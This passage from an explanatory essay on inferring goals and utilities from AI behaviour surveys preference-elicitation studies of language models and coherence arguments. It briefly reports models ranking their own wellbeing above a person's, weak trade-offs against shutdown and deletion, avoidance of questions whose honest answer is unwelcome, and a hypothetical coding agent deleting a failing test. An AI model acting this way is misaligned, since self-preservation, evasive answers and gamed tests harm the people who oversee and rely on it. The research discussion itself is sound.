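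A claim to have recovered a model's objective in this way could mean three things. It might mean that the recovered reward ranks new pairs of replies as the developer's own reward would. It might mean that another model trained on the recovered reward behaves like the original, which is close to Abbeel and Ng's standard of success. Or it might mean that the model is pursuing this reward and will continue to do so in unfamiliar situations. Only the third attributes a goal to the model, and good results on the first two don't establish it.

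Suppose a developer trains a chatbot not to be cruel, and an outside auditor tries to infer the objective from its replies. She infers a reward function that penalises swear words. If every cruel reply in her data contains a swear word and no kind reply does, her function will rank all the test pairs correctly. A new chatbot trained on it may well score as highly as the original on the same tests. This is Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability in another setting, and it has the same remedy. She needs prompts for which the two objectives favour different replies, such as one that invites a cruel remark in polite language, and one from a user who swears cheerfully and wants the chatbot to join in.

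## Measuring a language model's preferences from its choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from whatever it happens to do. With a language model, a researcher can also ask which of two options it prefers, repeat this thousands of times, and summarise the answers as a utility function.

### From forced choices to utilities

The researcher first writes a list of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) used 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researcher then shows the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asks it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. This is a *forced choice* because there is no option for indifference. She asks each question several times, since a model normally picks its words partly at random, so its answer may change. She also swaps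 A and B, because some models favour one position, and tries other wordings.

She now has a percentage for each pair, and she looks for utilities that would produce those percentages. One common formula is Bradley-Terry:

probability of choosing i over j = exp(uᵢ) ÷ (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ))

Here uᵢ is the utility of outcome i. This is the softmax rule with two options and β fixed at 1. The Thurstone formula instead assumes that each utility fluctuates around an average μ, following a bell curve with variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment:

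probability of choosing i over j = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) ÷ √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a parrot in 15 answers out of 20, and a parrot over a horse in 15 out of 20. Under Bradley-Terry, odds of 3 to 1 mean a difference in utility of ln 3, or about 1.1. If we set the horse at 0, the parrot is at 1.1 and the kayak at 2.2. The formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak over the horse with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. With every variance fixed at 0.5, the Thurstone formula gives utilities of 0, 0.67 and 1.35 and predicts 91%. The researcher can test these predictions by offering the model a choice between the kayak and the horse.

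Suppose a model picks a kayak over a parrot, the parrot over a horse, and the horse over the kayak, each two times in three. Its preferences form a *cycle*, which no set of utilities can reproduce. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry utilities are all equal, which would make the model look indifferent even though it favors one option in every pair.

Three outcomes leave only one prediction to check, but 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. If utilities fitted to some of those pairs predict the model's choices in the others, we have learned something about the model. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, adds checks of consistency. The researchers ask the same question ten times with randomness turned off and require at least 95% agreement on average. They also compare rankings across five separate runs and across different wordings.

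### Reward models and the training signal

Developers use similar formulas in training. They show people two replies to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They then fit a *reward model*, a program that scores replies so that the score differences match people's choices, and train the language model to write replies that score highly. If people prefer a polite reply to a blunt one three times out of four, a Bradley-Terry reward model should score the polite reply about 1.1 higher.

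That number describes the raters' choices, and therefore the training signal. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values. The trained chatbot may have learned to value politeness, or only to use phrases that raters find polite, much as the mouse may have learned to want door 1. To measure the chatbot's preferences, researchers have to fit the utilities to the chatbot's own choices.

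A reward model may not capture raters' settled preferences either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports a small survey in which 15 people rated how harmful some prompts were on a scale from 1 to 100. Two of the prompts each had two wordings with the same meaning, and changing the wording shifted the mean rating by an average of 17.7 points. Only one of the two shifts was statistically significant, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

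### Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They usually put each prompt to a model ten times, averaged the answers over both orders of the two options, and fitted a Thurstone model to the results. They asked about only some of the pairs. After each round of questions they refitted the utilities and chose new pairs, favouring those whose outcomes had similar utilities and had been compared few times.

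More capable models were more coherent by several measures. They more often chose the same outcome when the order of the options changed. They also produced fewer cycles. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of triples, whereas random choices would produce them in a quarter. The utilities fitted to more capable models also predicted held-out choices more accurately. "More capable" here mostly means a higher score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

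Some of the comparisons are easy, which makes the low rate of cycles less impressive. For example, the list includes both an asteroid devastating the Earth and a gift of $10, which a model can rank consistently without finely graded values.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave a gamble a utility closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. They then asked each model open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum it would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

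Their most widely quoted results are exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N lives there, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, ranked about 10 American lives equal to 1 Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

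These ratios can be extreme even when a model only slightly favours one country, if its choices depend little on the number of lives. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b produces a ratio of 10, since exp(2.3) is about 10. If a is 0.1 for both, a gap of 0.23 produces the same ratio.

### Answers that change with the question

Even the best of these models sometimes chose the same letter when the order of the options was reversed. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between a car and $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Treating "always A" as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices in many models. These results are a good reply to the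 objection that order effects show models have no preferences, but they leave open what a model would do if it could decline to choose.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" for every pair of countries on a five-point scale. They averaged the ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so this isn't an exact repetition of the original experiment.

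The two results are compatible. GPT-4o may have weak leanings that appear only when it has to choose, in which case "10 American lives for 1 Japanese life" greatly overstates them. Or it may have learned to say that all lives are equal without this affecting its other choices. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright. The neutral answers show that the ranking depends on the form of the question, but they don't prove that the leanings are unreal.

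Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the answer in words instead of by number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's own answers. In another test, models judged cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. When models had to give reasons first, the average ratings changed by 0.770 for letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook, but by only 0.015 for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. Asking for separate ratings instead of a comparison never had an effect above 0.168.

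By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or put pages of software code before the question. The difference may be partly due to the measure, since a correlation across outcomes ranging from wonderful to catastrophic can stay high even when many answers about similar outcomes change.

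Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested finer distinctions. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying the feature that made it attractive or unattractive. Another model checked the order, and they kept 100 of these ladders. They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should choose an outcome at least as often when it gets better. They counted how many of the seven-step sequences never went down:

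| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

"Reasoning" means the model works through the question before answering. It helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, since one answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail, and it covered only three models from one family. Still, Ajayi and colleagues have good evidence that a model whose choices from a fixed list contain few cycles may still not respond sensibly to small improvements.

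Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that some models have several rankings. They asked seven open models which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. If a model with one noisy ranking chooses the kayak over the parrot 75% of the time, and the parrot over the horse equally often, it should choose the kayak over the horse at least 75% of the time. Nearly all the models broke this rule more than noise would explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed.

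The rule assumes that the noise is equally large for every option. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* allows some options to be noisier than others, and that alone can break the rule. But Chawla and colleagues also found cycles, which unequal noise in this model can't produce. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

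A mixture of rankings can explain this. Suppose that each time it answers, a model uses one of three rankings at random: kayak, parrot, horse; parrot, horse, kayak; or horse, kayak, parrot. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce the two-in-three cycle described earlier. Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, but the jokes required about three. The rankings needn't be separate sets of values, though, since Qwen 2.5 14B also required about three for city populations, where there is a correct answer. A mixture also doesn't rule out other explanations, such as one general goal that favours different answers in different contexts.

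### Choices that the model has to carry out

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. Gu, Wang and Han applied the distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), comparing the general principles a model endorses with its decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a decision about an imaginary runaway trolley is still hypothetical. Their stricter standard requires the choice to have some consequence for the model.

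Even the looser comparison depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first through abstract questions and then through choices in dilemmas. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so 48% to 100% of the time. Leaving out those answers raised the correlation between the two rankings from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few definite choices remained. So a high correlation here is between the definite preferences a model stated and the choices it was forced to make in dilemmas.

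Wang and colleagues had 20 models from ten companies do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model could do a short version of a task or one twice as long. For the same length of output, models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which means that a model otherwise equally likely to choose either question would avoid the one with the unwelcome answer about 86% of the time.

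Models also preferred questions designed to draw out the kind of text they write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this preference "leisure" seeking. Some of the effect may come from how well the questions were written, because the researchers also found that models prefer well-written questions, and a language model helped write the leisure questions while the others came from the website Quora. The researchers acknowledge that the features they labelled may only be correlated with whatever the models respond to.

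The evidence that coherence increases with capability is fairly good for some sets of options and poor for others. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. This weakened to −0.60 when the researchers excluded models with a strong bias towards one position. For choices between professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which was not statistically significant.

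Developers have started to run such tests before release. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported revealed preferences in its system cards (documents published with a new model) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. Wang and colleagues criticise these tests for covering only Anthropic's own models and five features of tasks: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and how much agency the task involves.

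Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck looked for preferences about more serious matters in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025). In their game, a model could earn more points by accepting a penalty, such as being shut down. A model that had preferences about both points and the penalty should give up points to avoid the penalty as it becomes more severe. For GPT-5, they classed the trade-offs involving shutdown and deletion as weak and unstable, and found no trade-off between points and human oversight.

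Revealed preferences also depend on beliefs, as they did for the mouse. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for medical diagnoses and, separately, for the probability that the patient was ill. Suppose a model thinks the probability is 30% and diagnoses the illness. If it can't defer the decision, this makes sense only if missing the illness is at least 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. If it really thought the probability was 60%, the same diagnosis would make sense with a ratio as low as 0.67. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with a ratio of this kind. All the models struggled to describe the ratio their decisions implied, or to adopt a different one on request.

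A more demanding test is whether a model will work harder for the outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry was written for preferred the entries for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

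The models could have done better work, because urging them to make an effort produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time. They may not have believed the sponsor was real. But they did not ignore the prize altogether, because when it would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. The experiment shows that a utility function can predict choices very well and fail to predict effort. It doesn't rule out that the utilities affect other behaviour, such as which task a model picks.

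Fitted preferences also transfer unevenly to other kinds of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the models' decisions in the last round of several games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently off for the model's own monetary payoff. For a partner's payoff or the environment, the size of the error varied by game and model.

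### What a good fit shows

A good fit shows that the choices are consistent enough for a list of numbers to summarise them, but not that the numbers measure desire. Chawla and colleagues found that one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 3 12B's answers about which of two cities had more people, which doesn't show that Gemma wants cities to be large. The same formula fits judgements of size, guesses about what an examiner wants to hear, and preferences. A researcher may have some idea which of these she is measuring from the question she asked, but she can't confirm it from the fit.

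Examining a model's internal activity can also help measure its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from this activity, and the probes worked better in larger models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of activity that predicted which tasks two models would choose. Strengthening or weakening the pattern in one of them, Gemma 3 27B, changed its choices, which is evidence that the pattern helps to cause them. Fitting a utility function to the choices could not show this. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant also predicted and steered the choices of an "evil" character the model was playing, although the character's preferences tended to be the reverse of the assistant's. A utility function fitted to the assistant may therefore be badly wrong about the same model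 in another role.

Neither the utilities nor the pattern explains why the model ranks the options as it does. A model that prefers a kayak to a parrot and a parrot to a horse may like boats, or it may dislike having things to look after. The first explanation predicts that it would choose a racing yacht over a cactus, and the second predicts the opposite. The fitted utilities are consistent with both and include no values for a cactus or a yacht, so the researcher would have to offer the model that choice to distinguish between them.

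## Why very general goals fit almost any behaviour

The observer of the model that ranks a kayak above a parrot and a parrot above a horse could also explain its choices by saying that it wants whatever appeals to it most at the time. This explanation fits every choice the model has made, and it will fit the next one whether the model picks the yacht or the cactus.

People sometimes dismiss goal attributions by saying that you can explain anything that way. They could mean that for every behaviour there is some goal that fits it, or that a single goal fits every behaviour. The difference is like that between every lock having a key and one key opening every lock. Both claims are true, but they have different proofs, and each is a reason to avoid a different mistake.

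### A goal for each behaviour, and one goal for all of them

For any policy, we can construct a goal that it fits. Let h be everything that has happened up to some moment, and define U(h, a) as 1 if a is the action the policy takes after h, and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, a system that follows the policy scores 100, the maximum, while one that departs from it at any step scores at most 99. The system therefore maximises U. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives this construction and notes that others had used it before him. If the system sometimes tosses a coin, U can give 1 to each action the coin might select. Tossing the coin is then optimal, but so is always taking the same one of those actions.

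A goal that gives every state a reward of 1 fits every behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, any policy earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, so all policies are optimal. No experiment in inverse reinforcement learning can rule out this constant reward. An agent with this reward is indifferent between outcomes, but it may happen to behave exactly like one that wants cheese. Amin and Singh conclude that a method guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would have to misjudge some agents that do want cheese. Their definition of success therefore lets a method give any answer when the agent is indifferent.

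The utility function U is an overfitted attribution. It rules out nearly all behaviour, but only someone who already has the policy can write it down, and that person learns nothing more from it. The constant reward is a vacuous attribution, which anyone can write down without looking at the system. The claim "this system is maximising some utility function" is also vacuous, because some utility function will fit whatever the system does, even though most particular ones rule out a great deal.

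### Counting what a goal rules out

A goal can be more or less vacuous. Suppose a mouse faces a door on each of ten mornings and either goes in or stays put. It makes ten yes-or-no decisions, so it could follow any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, deterministic policies. If N of these policies satisfy a proposed goal, the goal carries log₂(1,024 ÷ N) bits of information about what the mouse will do. Suppose also that there is cheese behind the door on four of the mornings, and the mouse can smell it.

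| Proposed goal | Policies that satisfy it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Go in when there is cheese and at no other time | 1 | 10 |
| Get all the cheese | 64 | 4 |
| Get cheese at least once | 960 | 0.09 |
| Be somewhere | 1,024 | 0 |

"Get all the cheese" fixes the mouse's decision on four of the ten mornings and leaves it free on the other six, so 2⁶, or 64, policies fit it. "Get cheese at least once" fits every policy except the 64 that miss the cheese on all four mornings, even though it sounds like a real goal.

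The bits also measure how strongly success can support the attribution. A mouse that tossed a coin every morning would get all the cheese with probability 1/16. If a mouse that wanted all the cheese were certain to get it, seeing the mouse succeed would multiply the odds of "wants all the cheese" over "tosses a coin" by 16. An observer who had given "wants all the cheese" a probability of 1% would then give it about 14%. Success would raise that probability from 1% to 91% for the goal that only one policy satisfies, and leave it at 1% for "be somewhere".

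But she has to propose the goal before she watches the mouse. If she watches first and then says it wanted to go in on exactly the mornings when it did, she has picked one of 1,024 equally narrow goals, one of which was bound to fit. Specifying which one takes 10 bits, which cancels the 10 bits the goal seemed to explain. The utility function U has the same fault on a larger scale.

The count depends on how the observer describes the decisions. If she recorded every movement of the mouse's paws, there would be vastly more policies, and going through a door would look like a much greater feat. A low count also doesn't prove that the goal is absent, because a mouse in a room full of cheese may want cheese badly without its behaviour there showing it.

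### Comparing a system with random policies

Most systems satisfy a goal only partly. A measure proposed by Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, allows for this by asking how likely a random policy is to do at least as well as the system:

g = −log₂(probability that a random policy scores at least as high as the system does)

Suppose the proposed goal is to go in when there is cheese and stay out when there is none, with one point for each morning the mouse gets right. If it gets all ten right, only 1 policy in 1,024 does as well, and g is 10 bits. If it gets nine right, 11 policies do at least as well, and g is 6.5 bits. With eight right, g is 4.2 bits, and with five right, the average for coin flips, it is 0.7 bits. If the proposed goal instead gives every outcome the same utility, every random policy does at least as well as the mouse, so the probability is 1 and g is 0.

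These figures treat all policies as equally likely. Kosoy's own versions can draw the random policies from a distribution that favours simple programs, so a system gets little credit for what a very simple program would also achieve. She has also proposed weighing the result against the complexity of the goal, which counts against goals like U that merely copy the policy.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe their measure as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's, but it doesn't require the observer to propose a particular goal. It compares two procedures for producing a policy. The first picks a reward function at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and the second picks a policy at random. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to have come from the first. This gives some content to the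 claim that a system has a goal of some kind, because the first procedure produces policies that are good for many reward functions more often than policies that are good for very few.

They tested this in 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. Half of the policies were optimal for a random reward and half were random, and they trained simple classifiers to tell them apart. The most useful clue was how often the policy made the agent stay in the same state. Optimal policies did this less and tended to keep more states within reach. But this clue reflects the rewards they sampled. A mouse that is sitting on its cheese and wants to keep it will also stay put, and a classifier that relied on the clue would misclassify it as having no goal.

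### Lecterns, egoists and revealed preference

Philosophers and economists knew this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. This goal does rule something out, since a lectern that rolled towards the door would refute it. If we watched the lectern stay put ten times, and assumed that otherwise it would move or stay with equal probability, the goal would improve our predictions by 10 bits. But everyone already knows that furniture stays put, and the goal adds nothing to that knowledge. An attributed goal has to predict behaviour better than what the observer already knew, which is a harder test than beating chance.

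*Psychological egoism* is the theory that everything people do is ultimately aimed at their own benefit. Joel Feinberg's essay "Psychological Egoism" discusses a story in which Abraham Lincoln was defending the theory to a fellow passenger in a coach when he saw some piglets drowning in mud. Lincoln stopped the coach and pulled them out. His companion asked how that was selfish, and Lincoln answered that it was the very essence of selfishness, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them.

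Feinberg replies that Lincoln would not have lost his peace of mind by leaving the pigs unless he already cared about them, so his relief is evidence of a desire that was not about himself. He also objects that the egoist starts from a truism, that people act on their own desires, and draws a substantive conclusion about what those desires are for. If rescuing the pigs is selfish and driving past would have been selfish too, then "selfish" no longer distinguishes one action from another, and the theory only stipulates how to use a word. This does not show that people are ever unselfish. An egoist who predicts that people will stop helping, and feel no guilt, once they are sure nobody will find out has a theory that could turn out to be false.

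Amartya Sen's "Rational Fools" (1977) criticises economists who define preference by choice. On their definition, a woman who takes x when she could have had y prefers x, and her utility is just a number that records this. As long as she is consistent, she necessarily maximises her own utility, whether she is a complete egoist or gives everything away. Sen tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this is unfair. Asked which he would have chosen, he says the small one, and the second boy replies that he has no reason to complain, since he has it. The joke works because the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness while wanting the large one, which we can't say if we define his preference by his choice.

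Sen's argument shows that a preference defined this way summarises choices and can't explain them. The definition still has some content, because a person who chooses x over y and then immediately y over x has broken the rule of consistency. But an economist determined to save the rule can describe the options more finely, for example by treating "x" and "x after having just had y" as different things to want.

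### Does utility maximisation say anything about AI?

Researchers in AI safety have had much the same argument about advanced AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) discusses an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. It ends up where it started with $150 less. A capable agent should notice this waste and stop, so an observer should not expect to see it travel in such a loop. An agent whose preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, one of which rules out circular preferences, behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Many people took this to mean that advanced AI systems will pursue goals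 single-mindedly, and that they will be dangerous if the goals are even slightly wrong.

Shah objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, since every possible agent maximises some utility function over histories. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to be pursuing anything, and nobody can exploit them, because there is nothing they are trying to keep. Most of the axioms concern gambles, and without uncertainty they require little more than that preferences not be circular. An observer can always satisfy that requirement by ranking the history that occurred above all the others. Shah concludes that looking like a maximiser of expected utility is a "vacuous constraint" on behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts his reasoning on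 this point.

Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and he expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. He concludes only that these facts about engineers and machines don't follow from the theorem.

His critics mostly accept the logic and dispute its importance. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that pressure towards coherence changes what behaviour we should expect. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes but does so inconsistently. Unlike the twitching robot, the traveller who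 wants to be in a nice city and also wants to keep its money has a reason to stop going round in circles, and once it stops, it will pursue both goals more effectively.

Defenders of the original argument also say that developers generally reward systems for results. A system that spends its time and money going in circles will score badly, so training should remove that behaviour and any odd preference that would justify it. I think this is the best reply, but it relies on a premise about how developers train their systems, the kind of premise Shah said was missing.

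Another reply is that most of the policies that cause problems for the theory could not physically exist. If an agent receives one yes-or-no signal at each step, after 300 steps it could have had any of 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) histories. A policy with an unrelated response to each history would need a table with more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so real systems must have policies with shorter descriptions. This rules out nearly all the arbitrary policies, but not the twitching robot's, because its description is very short.

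### Restricting what utility may depend on

The trip round the three cities looks foolish only if utility depends solely on the traveller's current city and how much money it has. Suppose the traveller could always stay put for free. If its best option in San Francisco is to pay to go to San Jose, then being in San Jose must have a higher long-run value than being in San Francisco. By the same reasoning, Berkeley must have a higher value than San Jose, and San Francisco a higher value than Berkeley. No numbers can satisfy all three conditions, so no utility function of this kind fits the trip. If utility can depend on the whole history, a utility function that values round trips would fit the trip.

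Ngo argues that the restriction excludes too much. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. This is an intelligible goal, but no snapshot of the world at a single moment could show whether she had succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. He adds that the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because by then it is older and perhaps sunburnt. Its choices are inconsistent only if we ignore such differences, and the axioms don't specify which differences to ignore. Ngo later wrote that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence, one for snapshots and one for histories, were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

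Reinforcement learning researchers have proved exact results about the effect of such restrictions. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. In their simplest example, an agent moves between two rooms and has the same two actions in each. Suppose the actions are pulling a red lever and pulling a blue lever, and either one sends the agent to the other room. The task is to pull the red lever in one room and the blue lever in the other, and it doesn't matter which room gets which.

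Suppose that some reward makes both acceptable policies, red-blue and blue-red, optimal with a total value of 10 each. Together they use all four combinations of room and lever, so the rewards for those combinations add up to 20. The unacceptable policies, red-red and blue-blue, together use the same four combinations, so their values also add up to 20. Neither can be worth more than 10, the optimal value, so each is worth exactly 10. Any Markov reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. The same difficulty arises for an agent on a grid whose task is to keep moving in one direction, whichever direction that is.

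This result does not make it informative to say that a system maximises *some* reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, provided that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. As with U, the reward is 1 for the action that the policy takes in each state and 0 for the others. A constant reward is also a Markov reward, and it makes every policy optimal. Abel and colleagues rule out certain *sets* of acceptable policies and certain rankings of policies from better to worse, so an observer who has watched one agent follow one policy in one environment can't use their theorem to exclude anything.

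An observer can learn more about an agent's goal by watching it in several environments. Abel and colleagues proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Suppose a mouse chooses cheese over bread in one maze and bread over cheese in another. If its reward can depend only on what it eats, a strict preference can explain either choice, but no single one explains both. The observer has to conclude that the mouse is indifferent, that it made a mistake, or that she was wrong about what its reward depends on.

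Restrictions on goals that are tight enough to rule anything out tend to rule out reasonable goals too. Skalse and Abate found that, for three familiar kinds of task, a Markov reward usually can't reproduce a person's ranking of all policies. If someone has several objectives, a single Markov reward can express only a weighted sum of them. It can't express wanting the worst-served objective to do as well as possible, because the best action may then depend on which objective has done badly so far. It also generally can't express caution, such as preferring a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. And it usually can't express the requirement that the agent always be *able* to return to where it started, since that concerns what the agent could do and not only what it does.

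The claim that a system "maximises utility" is only as informative as the restrictions placed on the utility function. Anyone who uses the claim to predict what an AI system will do should explain what the utility depends on and give evidence that the system's goals depend on the same things.

### Signs of a vacuous goal

An observer can ask what the system would have to do to prove her wrong, even though she rarely has a list of 1,024 policies to count. Suppose she says that a coding agent wants to be useful. If she can't name anything the agent might do that would make her withdraw the claim, then what it has done so far isn't evidence for the claim.

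It is also a bad sign if the observer would have accepted opposite actions, in the same circumstances, as evidence for the goal. Suppose the agent deletes a failing test, and she says it was being useful by clearing away an obsolete check. If it had kept the test, she would have said it was being useful by preserving a warning. Opposite actions can confirm a real goal when the circumstances differ. For example, a mouse that wants cheese turns left or right depending on where the cheese is.

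A subtler sign is that the observer keeps adjusting the system's beliefs to save the goal. When the mouse walks into an empty room, she says it must have thought the cheese was there. Sometimes this is true, as it was for the mouse that slept in a sealed box while the experimenter moved the cheese, but there the observer had evidence about the belief before the mouse chose. Without such evidence, the goal doesn't help predict which door the mouse will choose. Suppose the observer is equally ready to say that the mouse thought the cheese was behind door 1, 2, 3 or 4. With the same softmax probabilities as before (0.9 for the door it believes the cheese is behind, 1/30 for each other door), a mouse that wants cheese picks door 1 with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 1/30 = 0.25. A mouse that doesn't care about cheese picks door 1 with the same probability, and the same is true of the other three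 doors. For the goal to predict anything, the observer would have to say what else the supposed belief implies, for example that the mouse will change doors once it has sniffed at all four.

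## Choosing how general the attributed goal should be

After discarding every vacuous goal, an observer will usually have several left. If a mouse goes to the cheese every morning, it may want cheese, or food of any kind, or to stay alive. Each of these goals rules out some behavior, and all of them fit what the observer has seen. Choosing among them is the problem of granularity, and the choice affects what the observer predicts the mouse will do when the cheese runs out.

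Philosophers have a similar dispute about frogs. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies and therefore food. The state of its visual system just before it strikes might represent a fly, or food, or something small and dark. A frog will also snap at an inedible pellet that someone moves past it. This is a mistake if the state represents food, but if it represents small dark things, the frog saw correctly and was unlucky. Similarly, a mouse that takes food other than cheese has made a mistake if it wanted cheese, but not if it wanted any food. An observer therefore has to choose a description of a system's goal before she can count its mistakes.

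### Ten mornings at the four doors

Suppose the experimenter now shuffles the cheese, the other food and the two empty rooms every night, and lets the mouse sniff at all four doors in the morning so that it knows what it is choosing. The observer considers three goals:

- A mouse that wants cheese takes the cheese door with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 1/30.
- A mouse that wants food takes each of the two food doors with probability 0.45 and each empty room with probability 0.05.
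- A mouse that only wants to go through some door takes each with probability 0.25.

Over ten mornings, the mouse chooses the cheese nine times and the other food once. For each goal, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the ten choices, which gives 0.9⁹ × 1/30 for "cheese", 0.45¹⁰ for "food" and 0.25¹⁰ for "any door". The table compares these results with those for a mouse that chose each food five times, and includes two more goals, explained below.

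| Attributed goal | Nine cheese, one other food | Five cheese, five other food |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.0129 | 0.000000024 |
| Food | 0.00034 | 0.00034 |
| Any door | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 |
| Both foods, in an unknown ratio | 0.0032 | 0.00013 |
| Exactly this sequence of doors | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 |

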